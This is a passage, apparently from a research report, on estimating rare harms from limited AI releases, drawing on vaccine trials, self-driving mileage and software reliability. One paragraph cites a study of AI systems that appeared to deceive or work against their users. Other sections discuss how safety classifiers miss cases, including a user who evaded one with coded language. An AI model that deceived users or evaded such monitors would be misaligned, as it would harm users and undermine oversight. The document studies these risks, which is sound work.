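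Randomly assigned access is also hard to enforce. People on the waitlist may use another company's product, which makes the groups more alike and hides some of the harm. Participants know which group they are in, so those with access may be quicker to report a problem and blame the AI system. Asking everyone the same questions at the same times reduces this difference but costs more.

### What vaccine trials missed

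Vaccine makers face a similar problem because their products go to millions of healthy people after being tested on thousands. RotaShield, a vaccine against the stomach virus rotavirus, reached the US market in 1998. It could cause intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into another and blocks it. Even without a vaccine, about one infant in 2,000 to 3,000 develops the condition during the first year of life.

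CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, a history by the US public health agency, gives the results of 27 earlier trials of several candidate vaccines. Five cases of intussusception occurred among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one among 4,633 who received a placebo. If the vaccines had no effect, at least five of the six cases would still be in the vaccinated group 39% of the time. The reviewers found no link, but the manufacturer's package insert listed intussusception as a possible side effect. Only about 7,000 infants had received RotaShield itself. CDC later estimated that the vaccine caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants, so only 0.7 to 1.4 extra cases would be expected among those 7,000.

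By June 1999, doctors had given about 1.5 million doses of rotavirus vaccine. By early July, a national side-effect reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception, a type of bowel obstruction. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999) estimated that 14 to 16 infants would have developed the condition by chance in the week after a dose. The count alone was therefore unremarkable, but such systems receive reports of only some cases, and 12 of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose.

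CDC also looked at two studies then under way. Among 9,802 vaccinated infants in a Californian health plan, the rate of the condition in the week after a dose was 5.7 times the rate among unvaccinated infants. But only three vaccinated infants had developed the condition at any time, and the 95% interval for that ratio ran from 0.7 to 50. The Minnesota study found a similar rate in the week after vaccination. Neither study was large enough to establish whether the vaccine increased the risk, but because all the evidence suggested that it did, CDC recommended postponing further doses.

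*Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* describes how investigators then searched hospital records in 19 states for infants who had the condition, matched them with healthy infants of the same age and compared the two groups' vaccinations. They needed only 429 infants with intussusception and 1,763 without it, whereas a trial would have had to follow hundreds of thousands of infants to produce that many cases. Together with a study in health plans, the investigation established that the risk was 20 to 30 times the normal level in the two weeks after the first dose. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October 1999. Investigators could use the same method for an AI harm if they could find out which AI systems the affected people had used.

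Merck was developing the next vaccine, RotaTeq, and planned a trial around this one side effect. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes the trial's design. The trial enrolled about 70,000 infants at more than 500 sites in 11 countries and gave half a placebo. Staff phoned or visited families 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose and completed the safety follow-up for more than 99.9% of infants.

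Even in a trial this large, the planners expected only eight cases across both groups among the first 60,000 infants if the vaccine was harmless. Eight cases were too few to show that the vaccine was as safe as the placebo, so the planners instead required that the upper end of the 95% interval for the relative risk (the rate with the vaccine divided by the rate with the placebo) be no higher than 10. With eight cases, the vaccine would pass only if at most four were in the vaccinated group. An independent board also checked each new case against a boundary for stopping the trial early. In simulations by Heyse and colleagues, a vaccine as risky as RotaShield had an 85% to 91% chance of crossing the boundary, and a harmless one had a 6% chance.

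RotaTeq passed its safety trial of 68,038 infants. *Safety and Efficacy of a Pentavalent Human–Bovine (WC3) Reassortant Rotavirus Vaccine* (2006) reported a relative risk of intussusception of 0.8, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 1.8. A trial of a competing vaccine, Rotarix, in 63,225 infants found six cases in the vaccinated group and seven in the placebo group. According to *Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants*, trials of this size should have revealed a risk as large as RotaShield's.

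The trials were too small to detect the risks that researchers found later. *Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants* (2014) analysed 507,874 first doses of RotaTeq and estimated about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 infants who received one, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 3.2. At that rate, about 0.5 extra cases would be expected in the RotaTeq trial's vaccinated group. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Monovalent rotavirus vaccine elevates intussusception risk* reports another US study, which estimated the risk for Rotarix at 5.3 per 100,000 infants. That study found no significant increase for RotaTeq, so estimates of such small risks can differ even after years of routine use.

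Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine carried a still rarer risk of blood clots combined with a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. US regulators authorised the vaccine on 27 February 2021. They recommended a pause on 13 April, after reports of six people with low platelets and clots in the veins that drain the brain (Shay, Gee and colleagues, 2021, *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*). By May 2022, there were 60 confirmed cases of clots with low platelets, in the brain or elsewhere, among 18 million recipients, and nine of those cases were fatal (CIDRAP, *FDA limits J&J COVID vaccine as dose shortage looms*). The regulator estimated the rate at 3.23 cases per million doses (State of Michigan, 2022).

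At that rate, a trial would have to vaccinate about 930,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing even one case. If it vaccinated 35,000, as the RotaTeq trial did, the chance would be 11%. Yet after the vaccine's release, six reports were enough to pause its use, whereas 15 reports about RotaShield had been within the range expected by chance. This is probably because the background rates differed. Bowel obstruction was a familiar illness in infants, while the combination of clots and low platelets was unusual enough to stand out.

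### How far self-driving cars must travel

For self-driving cars, the natural comparison is with human drivers. In 2013, US road traffic caused 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), used these rates to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. The times in the table assume a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

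| What the test should establish | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries | Miles needed for reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no such event occurs (95% confidence) | 275 million (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The cars' own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate (95% confidence) | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
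| Rate below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower (95% confidence, 80% power) | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The distances in the first row come from the rule of three. For deaths, 3 divided by a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles is 275 million miles. The distances in the second row are much longer because they must include many events. With x deaths, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x times the estimate, so a margin of 20% requires 96 deaths.

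For the last row, Kalra and Paddock let H be the human rate and λ the lower rate of the self-driving cars. The distance is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

where 1.645 sets the confidence at 95% and 0.842 sets the power at 80%. The difference between the rates is squared, so an improvement of 5% instead of 20% raises the distance for deaths from 11 billion to 215 billion miles. Even these distances are optimistic, because the formula treats the human rate as fixed and exactly known. In fact it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

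Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish the safety of self-driving cars by test-driving alone before selling them to the public. Ten years later, Waymo reports that its public taxi service had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, across five US metropolitan areas. That is almost the shortest distance in Kalra and Paddock's table for deaths. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars were in 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death and 82% fewer that caused any injury.

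These reductions are far larger than the 20% in the table, so much less driving is needed to establish them. In data up to March 2026, covering about 220 million miles, Waymo reported 47 fewer crashes in the more serious group than human drivers would have had, a 94% reduction. That means about three crashes instead of about 50, a difference too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

The evidence about deaths alone is weaker. At the 2013 national rate, 270 million miles of driving would lead to about three deaths, too few for a precise comparison even if Waymo's cars had none. The results also apply only to the conditions in which the cars drove. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts caution that the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads.

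A safety specialist writing in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, considers Kalra and Paddock's approach unrealistic because it ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Any developer would take many precautions, which give some grounds for confidence before the car reaches the road. The specialist and colleagues instead calculate how much driving increases that initial confidence, in effect treating it as an informative prior.

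### Testing software that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers had faced this problem decades earlier. A common requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that even a critical system that just met this requirement would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

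In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test life-critical software by running it. If the software fails once in a billion ten-hour flights, the average time to a failure is 10 billion hours. One copy would take 1.14 million years to run that long, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years. Either test would produce only one failure on average, too few to tell a good system reliably from a bad one.

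An AI system that runs in data centres can have many more copies than an aircraft computer. With 100 million sessions running at all times, it would accumulate 10 billion hours of operation in just over four days. But if members of the public are using those sessions, the test is a full release, and they bear the risk of the failures it is meant to detect.

Engineers have tried to shorten the wait by fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this method to an experimental program whose failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as its developers removed the first few bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard once 23 bugs were removed. The expected time to find the last of these was 340,000 years, because the remaining bugs would hardly ever cause a failure.

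Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in tests of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. So a developer that changes an AI system during a release cannot simply add the user-months without observed harm from before the change to those after it.

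Another approach is to combine several safeguards and multiply their failure rates. Suppose an AI model wrongly answers one dangerous request in 1,000, and a separate filter misses one in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail on one request in a million, and the developer can support that figure with a few thousand tests of each safeguard. But if one dangerous request in 10,000 has a wording that defeats both, the true rate of joint failure is about 100 times higher.

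Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested this assumption of independence by running 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Butler and Finelli conclude that such experiments can disprove independence in fairly unreliable systems but cannot establish it in extremely reliable ones. That would require measuring the rate of joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

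In Littlewood and Strigini's analysis, a failure-free run gives a developer with no prior knowledge only even odds of another equally long run. Such a developer who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must therefore first observe a billion failure-free hours. If the developer wants even odds of a million hours but can test for only 1,000, almost all of the confidence has to come from prior beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini looked for other evidence that could justify such beliefs, including a good record with similar products and mathematical proofs about the software. They judged that each could help, but that even the combined evidence would fall short of the strictest requirements.

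Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Faster computers had by then made much longer simulated tests practical, so more of the doubt lay in whether the simulation was realistic and whether the automated checks could recognise a failure. They rejected the idea that their earlier work had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, because the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the confidence required. When the evidence does not meet the requirement, they see three honest options: deploy the system with limited confidence, do not deploy it, or openly accept a less strict requirement at first.

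## Correcting for missed, clustered and unrepresentative cases

The rule of three assumes that the developer learns of every harmful event in the cohort. In practice some users never report what happened, and others never connect it with the AI system. Detection sensitivity, s, is the share of harmful events that the developer notices and attributes to the system. If the harm rate is p, a unit of exposure produces a noticed event with probability p × s. The chance of noticing nothing in n units is then (1 − ps)ⁿ, and setting this to 0.05 gives

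p ≈ 3/(ns)

If a developer notices only one case in ten, its upper bound on the rate of harm is ten times higher than if it noticed every case, and it needs ten times as much exposure to detect a given harm.

| Detection sensitivity | 95% upper bound after 10,000 user-months with no harm seen | User-months for a 95% chance of noticing a harm of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 in 10,000 | 3 million |
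| 50% | 6 in 10,000 | 6 million |
| 10% | 30 in 10,000 | 30 million |
| 6% | 50 in 10,000 | 50 million |
| 1% | 300 in 10,000 | 300 million |

At 10% sensitivity, the 25-year wait for a one-in-a-million harm with 10,000 users becomes 250 years. The correction also applies when the developer notices a case. One noticed case in 10,000 user-months gives an upper bound of 4.74 in 10,000 at full sensitivity and 47 in 10,000 at 10%.

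The developer rarely knows s exactly, and using an average value can mislead. If there is a 10% chance that the monitoring cannot recognise this kind of harm at all, the probability of noticing no harm in a month is at least 10%, however common the harm is. A month with no harm noticed therefore cannot give a 95% upper bound below 100% on the rate of harm. Testing the monitoring might help, but adding users would not.

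One such test is to plant artificial cases and count how many the monitoring finds. Another is to compare two sources, which epidemiologists call capture-recapture. For example, a staff review might find 20 cases of a milder harm while users report 10, with 4 cases on both lists. The review found 4 of the 10 cases that users reported, so its sensitivity is about 40% and the true total is about 50. This works only if the two lists are independent. If dramatic cases are more likely to appear on both, the method overstates sensitivity.

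### Under-reporting of drug reactions and AI incidents

Medical researchers have measured under-reporting for decades. In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. The middle half of the results ran from 82% to 98%, which means a sensitivity of 2% to 18%. At the median sensitivity of 6%, the upper bound on the harm rate after zero reports is about 17 times higher than the rule of three gives.

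Severe reactions were not reliably better reported. In five studies of general practice, the median share unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, but in five hospital studies it was 95% even for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which the national monitoring programme received reports of 4% of the country's 674 episodes over six years. By contrast, staff at one Australian centre had reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions. Because reporting rates vary so widely, a developer can't simply use a sensitivity estimated elsewhere.

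Nobody has a comparable percentage for AI incidents in general, because that would require a nearly complete count of incidents to compare with the reports. Mengesha and colleagues describe the stages at which an incident can drop out before it reaches a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and tell someone who will report it. The database must then pick up the report and accept it as within its scope. If 70% of the cases reaching each of these six stages passed it, only 12% of all cases would end up in the database.

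Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile mainly from news articles, for bad responses to suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, whereas they had estimated that 2.4 million and 4 million conversations contained such responses in those years. The database is therefore useless for counting bad responses. Even its trend was misleading, since entries rose sixfold while the estimated number of bad responses rose by a factor of 1.7. These figures do not give the database's sensitivity for deaths or injuries, because most of the conversations probably led to neither and would never have made the news.

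Databases can also count the same event several times. The OECD's monitor, which gathers news articles automatically, returned 77 matches for the same harm in the United States in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues found three individual cases after removing duplicates and general articles about the problem.

Other users of these databases report similar distortions:

- *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that reliance on the media over-represents large, English-speaking AI companies.
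- *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that slow harms such as growing dependency rarely produce a single event that anyone could report.
- *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, describes two opposing biases. Public attention to AI brings in more reports, but as AI becomes routine, each incident may attract less coverage.

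Mandatory reporting could eventually fill some of the gaps. According to Mengesha and colleagues, as of May 2026 only the European Union and California had laws in force or taking effect that require reports of AI incidents, and a New York law was due to start in 2027. The two state laws cover a handful of frontier developers and the most serious events, and do not require public disclosure.

For a limited release, the most useful data are the developer's own. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collected posts on the social network X about AI systems that appeared to deceive or work against their users. It argues that most such behaviour would go unposted, because some users do not recognise it and confidentiality often prevents professional developers from sharing transcripts. It concludes that the true rate is almost certainly higher than the rate in its data, and that only AI developers' internal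 monitoring could establish how much higher.

### Screening conversations automatically

A developer that runs the model on its own servers can screen conversations without waiting for reports, but when harms are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct alerts. Suppose ten of a month's 100 million conversations are seriously harmful, and the developer's classifier flags 90% of harmful conversations (its sensitivity) and 0.1% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). It would correctly flag nine conversations and wrongly flag about 100,000. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, would be about 0.009%.

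Reading all these alerts would take about 5,000 hours at three minutes each. If staff instead read a random 1,000, they have only a 9% chance of seeing any of the nine true cases. The formula for the upper bound should then use a sensitivity of 0.9%, because sensitivity must include the human review as well as the classifier.

Developers usually narrow the alerts with a second screening. If the two stages have sensitivities s₁ and s₂ and false-positive rates f₁ and f₂, and their errors are independent, the combined rates are

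sensitivity = s₁ × s₂ and false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂

A second classifier that was as good as the first and made independent errors would leave about eight true alerts and 100 false ones. Staff could read those in an afternoon, but sensitivity would fall from 90% to 81%. *Agentic Security* (2026) warns that the errors are often not independent, especially when both stages use the same family of AI models with different instructions. If the second classifier repeated 10% of the first one's false alerts, about 10,000 would remain.

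Using two stages can also reduce cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) studies a design in which a cheap classifier decides the clear conversations and passes the uncertain ones to a more expensive model. A conversation is uncertain if the cheap classifier's score falls between two thresholds, so moving the thresholds further apart sends more conversations to the expensive model.

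OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, which describes the model's safety tests, gives figures for a two-stage system. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a reasoning model then checks those for help with biological weapons and other dangerous content. The classifier found 96% of biology conversations with 74% precision, and the reasoning model found 84% of the dangerous content with 65% precision. The product of the two sensitivities, about 80%, is not an estimate for ordinary traffic, because OpenAI tested the reasoning model on deliberately difficult examples, including some that an earlier version had missed. The reasoning model's precision also doesn't apply to ordinary traffic, because it depends on how many of the test examples were dangerous.

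A more recent audit, *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot whose maker employs the lead author. It measured how often a user showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and Ash failed to offer crisis resources.

| Stage of the audit | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
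| Flagged by an AI judge | 576 | 224 |
| Already caught by Ash's own safety classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Read by clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, with no crisis resources offered | 3 | 0 |

The AI judge assessed each conversation four times. The threshold for passing a conversation on rose from one flag in September to three in December. The stricter threshold saved work without an obvious loss, since 318 of the September conversations had only one or two flags and none contained a failure.

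To test the judge, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing its verdicts and found six with signs of risk. At the stricter threshold, the judge had flagged all six, along with five of the other 594. Its precision was therefore 55%, thousands of times higher than in the example of 100 million conversations, mainly because signs of risk were far more common, appearing in 1% of Ash's conversations. If the same judge had to find ten cases among 100 million conversations, its false-positive rate of 0.84% would produce about 840,000 false alerts.

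Six detections out of six is also weak evidence of perfect sensitivity, since the 95% interval extends down to 54%. Stamatis and colleagues used this lower limit to correct their count of failures. If the judge had found only 54% of them, the three known failures would mean a total of about 5.5, or 0.028% of the sample. That figure ignores chance variation in the number of failures observed. The 95% upper bound for three observed events is 7.75, and dividing it by 0.54 gives about 14 failures, or 0.07% of the sample.

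In the random sample of 600 conversations, Ash offered crisis resources in all six that were risky. With no failures in 600 conversations, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.5% on the failure rate per conversation. But only those six conversations gave Ash an opportunity to fail in this way, and six successes alone are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% when a user is at risk. A large denominator can easily make a small test look reassuring, although in this case the wider audit makes a rate as high as 39% very unlikely.

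Enforcement figures are much larger and harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. Reversals were 11% of appeals and 0.4% of bans. Neither percentage is a false-positive rate for severe harm, because many wrongly banned users may never appeal and the bans cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported regions.

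Human reviewers can also lose cases that a classifier has flagged. O'Leary (2026), a vice president of OpenAI, described one such case in a letter to the Canadian government. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a person who later carried out an attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Reviewers banned the account but saw no credible and imminent planning, so they did not refer it to the police. The company discovered a second account only after the attacker's name became public. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the first account under its newer rules. This case counts as a detection if the developer is measuring the classifier, but as a miss if it is measuring whether the whole process leads to a warning.

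OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how trained staff assess flagged accounts, investigate the most serious ones further and notify the police of imminent threats. It also describes risks that become clear only over a long conversation or several conversations. For such harms, a classifier that judges each message separately could have a sensitivity close to zero.

### Repeated use by the same people

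Conversations with the same user are not independent. A person who is vulnerable to delusions today will probably be vulnerable tomorrow, and a programmer who gives an AI agent access to valuable files may do so every day. Each user's conversations therefore form a cluster, or group of related observations. The within-cluster correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the outcomes of two conversations with the same user.

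Let v be the variance of a single conversation's outcome, counted as 1 for harm and 0 for no harm. For m independent conversations, the variance of the total is mv. A correlation of ρ between any two conversations adds ρv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance becomes mv × (1 + (m − 1)ρ). The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of conversations by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

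With 100 conversations per user and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. One million conversations then carry roughly as much information as 1,000,000/5.95, or 168,000, independent ones.

Heavy users further reduce the effective sample size. *Sample Size Calculations for Partially Clustered Trials* explains that when a trial assigns whole clusters, the design effect depends on the correlation, the cluster sizes and the share of observations in clusters of each size. If half the users have ten conversations and half have 190, the average is still 100, but most conversations come from the heavy users. Weighted by conversations, the average cluster size is 181 and the design effect is 10, so the million conversations provide only as much information as 100,000 independent ones.

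Clusters can also be companies, schools or towns. *Conditional cash transfers to retain rural Kenyan women* describes a health trial that was expected to have 24 clusters of about 150 women in each arm, or 3,600 women per arm. With a correlation of 0.005 between women in the same cluster, the effective sample size was 2,063 per arm, and with a correlation of 0.025 it was 762. The effective sample size of a pilot with 24 companies of 150 employees each could shrink as much, even if employees of the same company were only slightly alike.

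For very rare events, the design effect is at best a rough guide to detection power, because it describes the variance of an estimated rate, whereas power depends on the chance of seeing no events at all. If the harm rate is one in a million, a correlation of 0.05 between a user's conversations means that after one harmful conversation, the chance of harm in any other conversation with that user is about 5%, or 50,000 times the average. This may be realistic for a harm that arises from a user's delusions, but not for a random software fault.

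Two patterns of risk can have the same harm rate and correlation but very different detection power. The table assumes 10,000 users with 100 conversations each and an average of one harm per million conversations.

| Pattern of risk | Correlation | Chance of at least one harmful conversation |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations independent | 0 | 63% |
| Estimate from the design effect | 0.05 | 15% |
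| One user in 50,000 is vulnerable, with a 5% chance of harm in each conversation | 0.05 | 18% |
| 95% of harm falls at random, and 5% falls on users harmed in every conversation | 0.05 | 61% |

A developer who has seen no events can't estimate the correlation from the release and must take it from another source. Correlations for common events may be a poor substitute. *Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network for surveillance* lists correlations for complications of pregnancy and childbirth. The correlation was 0.23 for severe preeclampsia, which affected 51% of the women in the study, and 0.005 for uterine rupture, which affected 0.3%. Most, but not all, of the other rare complications also had low correlations.

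The choice of software can also cause errors. Some programs report a correlation for a hidden continuous scale that the model assumes underlies each yes-or-no outcome. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* warns against using that correlation directly in the design effect.

Counting users instead of conversations avoids most of these difficulties. If none of 10,000 users suffered harm during the release, the usual upper bound of 3 in 10,000 applies to the share of users harmed, however correlated each person's conversations are. The bound still assumes that harms to different users are independent, which they are not if a single faulty update can harm them all.

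### Cohorts that differ from later users

Early adopters may be younger than later users, speak different languages, have different health problems and use the system for different tasks. Any of these differences can change the harm rate. Mengesha and colleagues note that most of the widely reported suicides in which chatbots allegedly played a role involved teenagers. Platforms where users talk to fictional characters are popular with teenagers and tend to validate what users say. An estimate based on all ChatGPT users could miss a higher rate among teenagers.

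Sensitivity can also differ between users. One person who talked to Ash had invented a code in which shapes and symbols stood for suicidal thoughts and scars, and colours for the level of danger. The safety classifier didn't flag anything when the person later used only the code. Harm could be just as hard to detect when someone writes in a language that the developer's staff and classifiers handle badly.

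If the developer knows how the cohort differs from later users, it can reweight the results. It calculates a rate for each group of users, then averages the rates, weighting each by that group's share of later users. The table gives invented results for a one-month release.

| Group | Users in the cohort | Cases | Rate | Share of later users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in technical jobs | 9,000 | 9 | 0.1% | 20% |
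| Everyone else | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 80% |

The simple rate is 14 cases among 10,000 users, or 0.14%. The reweighted rate is 0.2 × 0.1% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 0.42%, three times the simple rate. It is much less certain, because it depends mostly on five cases. Chance variation in the number of those cases alone gives a 95% interval from about 0.15% to 0.95%.

When there are no cases, reweighting leaves the estimated rate at zero but changes the upper bound. Let p₁ be the rate among people in technical jobs and p₂ the rate among everyone else. A month with no cases limits only the total expected number of cases, so 9,000 × p₁ + 1,000 × p₂ can be no more than about 3. The bound for later users is highest if people in technical jobs have no risk and everyone else has a rate of 3 in 1,000. Because 80% of later users are outside technical jobs, that bound is 0.8 × 3/1,000, or 24 in 10,000, eight times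 the usual 3 in 10,000. If the developer also noticed only one case in ten, the bound would be 2.4%.

Reweighting can't correct for a group with no members in the cohort. If 5% of later users will be under 18 and the cohort contains only adults, the release provides no data on the rate among minors. That rate could be anything up to 100%, so the upper bound for the whole population can't be lower than 5%, or 50 million of one billion users. That number is absurd as a prediction, and a developer could reasonably assume that minors' risk is within some multiple of adults', but the release would provide no evidence for that assumption. The alternatives are to recruit some members of the missing group, with suitable protection, or to keep the group out of the next stage as well.

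Reweighting also cannot correct for differences that the developer has not recorded. A 75-year-old who volunteers to test new software may be healthier and better at spotting errors than most people that age. People who intend to misuse the system are an extreme case, since they may stay away from a monitored release or lie about themselves to join it.

### Harms that come later or change with time

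Some harms appear only after the observation period. A user might follow bad medical advice for weeks before becoming ill, or install faulty code that fails months later. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 says that using the model to cause severe biological harm would probably take weeks or months.

A delay between exposure and harm has the same effect as a loss of sensitivity. If harmful advice is spread evenly over a one-month release and takes an average of two months to cause an injury, with a constant chance each day, only 21% of the injuries will have appeared by the end of the month. The zero-event bound is then almost five times weaker, even if the developer notices every injury as soon as it occurs. If the developer ends access but follows the same people for another six months, the share rises to 96%. Vaccine trials keep contacting participants after the last dose for the same reason.

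Detecting a harm that builds up over time requires longer exposure as well as longer follow-up. According to Mengesha and colleagues, people in several of the reported suicide cases had confided in chatbots over thousands of messages. At 70 messages a week, a user would take more than six months to send 2,000, and a one-month release to new users would end after each had sent about 300.

The harm rate can also change as people gain experience with an agent. They may learn to check its work before accepting it, which makes accidents less common, or they may come to trust it and let it act without supervision, which makes accidents more common or more serious.

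For example, suppose a harm's rate is one in 100,000 in a person's first month and doubles every month after that. Each of the two releases in the table provides 60,000 user-months.

| Release | Expected cases | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 new users for one month | 0.6 | 45% |
| 10,000 new users for six months | 6.3 | 99.8% |

If the rate fell with experience, the larger, shorter release would be better at detecting the harm, but its result would overstate the risk to established users. A developer who does not know whether the rate rises or falls with experience can keep observing some of the first cohort while adding new users, and report rates separately by length of use.

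The system itself also changes. For their estimates about suicide and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that ChatGPT's default model responded badly to 60% of the relevant conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Their 33% average for the year doesn't match the rate in any of the three periods, and they acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a single period. Pooling data from before and after an update could also hide a change for the worse, as in April 2025, when a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was excessively flattering.

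### Harms that depend on the number of users

All these corrections assume that harm happens to one user at a time. Some harms arise only when very many people or AI agents use the same system. For example, an assistant might advise 1% of its users to sell the same company's shares on the same morning. In a cohort of 10,000, 100 people selling $1,000 of shares each would sell $100,000 in total, which would hardly affect a large company's share price. Among one billion users, 10 million people would sell $10 billion of shares, which could cause a crash. The advice might be harmless in every conversation in the cohort, and no number of separate small releases would reveal the problem.

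Interactions between agents can grow faster than the number of users. A group of n agents forms n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 10,000 agents form about 50 million pairs and one billion agents form about 500 quadrillion. If every pair had a one-in-a-trillion chance of a harmful interaction each month, a cohort of 10,000 agents would produce an expected 0.00005 cases a month. Scaling that up by the number of users would predict five cases a month after full release, but the expected number would be 500,000.

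That calculation is a worst case, because no agent will deal with a billion others. If each agent has a fixed number of partners, harmful interactions grow in proportion to users, and the ordinary methods work again, provided that agents in the cohort meet each other as often as they would after full release. The agents of 10,000 users scattered around the world may never interact. Recruiting all 10,000 from one city or industry may produce many interactions to observe, but the results then come from a single cluster and may not apply elsewhere.

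## Allowing for a single malicious user

An accidental failure can happen to any user, so fewer users mean fewer failures. Misuse requires a user who intends harm, and a small cohort may or may not include one. If it does, that person may be able to harm far more people than the developer admitted to the release.

### The chance that a cohort includes an attacker

Let q be the share of capable malicious users in the pool from which the developer draws the cohort. These are people who are willing to cause a severe harm and skilled enough to make use of an AI system's help. If the developer picks n people independently, the chance that at least one of them is a capable malicious user is

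1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q, the fraction of users who are malicious, is one in a million, a random cohort of 10,000 users has about a 1% chance of including at least one. One billion users would include about 1,000.

When people apply for early access, capable malicious users may be over-represented because they have more reason than most to want a powerful new system. If they are 100 times as common among applicants as among the public, q rises to one in 10,000 and the chance that the cohort includes at least one rises to 63%. If 1,000 of them exist among one billion potential users, only 100 need to be among the first million applicants to produce this increase.

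Vetting that excludes 99% of malicious applicants brings the chance back to about 1%, while vetting that excludes 90% leaves it at 9.5%. If the developer also rejects half of the honest applicants and still fills all 10,000 places, the malicious share of the cohort doubles, and the chance with 99% exclusion rises to 2%.

The formula treats each account as a different person, but one person can apply for many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian operation that spread free accounts across 16 one-person organisations. If a release has room for one applicant in 100, someone who applies once has a 1% chance of getting in, which rises to 15% with 16 applications and 95% with 300. Identity checks make extra applications harder, though the same report describes a criminal group that used automation to get past such checks on other companies' websites.

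Vetting also does not protect against attackers who steal an approved user's access. If each of 10,000 honest users has a one in 10,000 chance of having their access stolen during the month, the chance that at least one attacker gets in is again 63%. According to Anthropic, a Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, with the stated goal of reaching a Claude model that had not yet been released. It tried more than a dozen routes, and all of them failed. Other groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. Because attackers seek out limited releases, a developer should not assume that they are as rare among applicants as among the public.

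Estimates of q are little better than guesses. For biology, *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports that participants in a Swiss project could point to only one large-scale misuse of research, the anthrax letters of 2001. A single event is compatible with an expected number from 0.05 to 4.74 over the same period, using one-sided 95% bounds. The count also leaves out people who gave up because they lacked help that an AI system might now provide.

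### From access to harm

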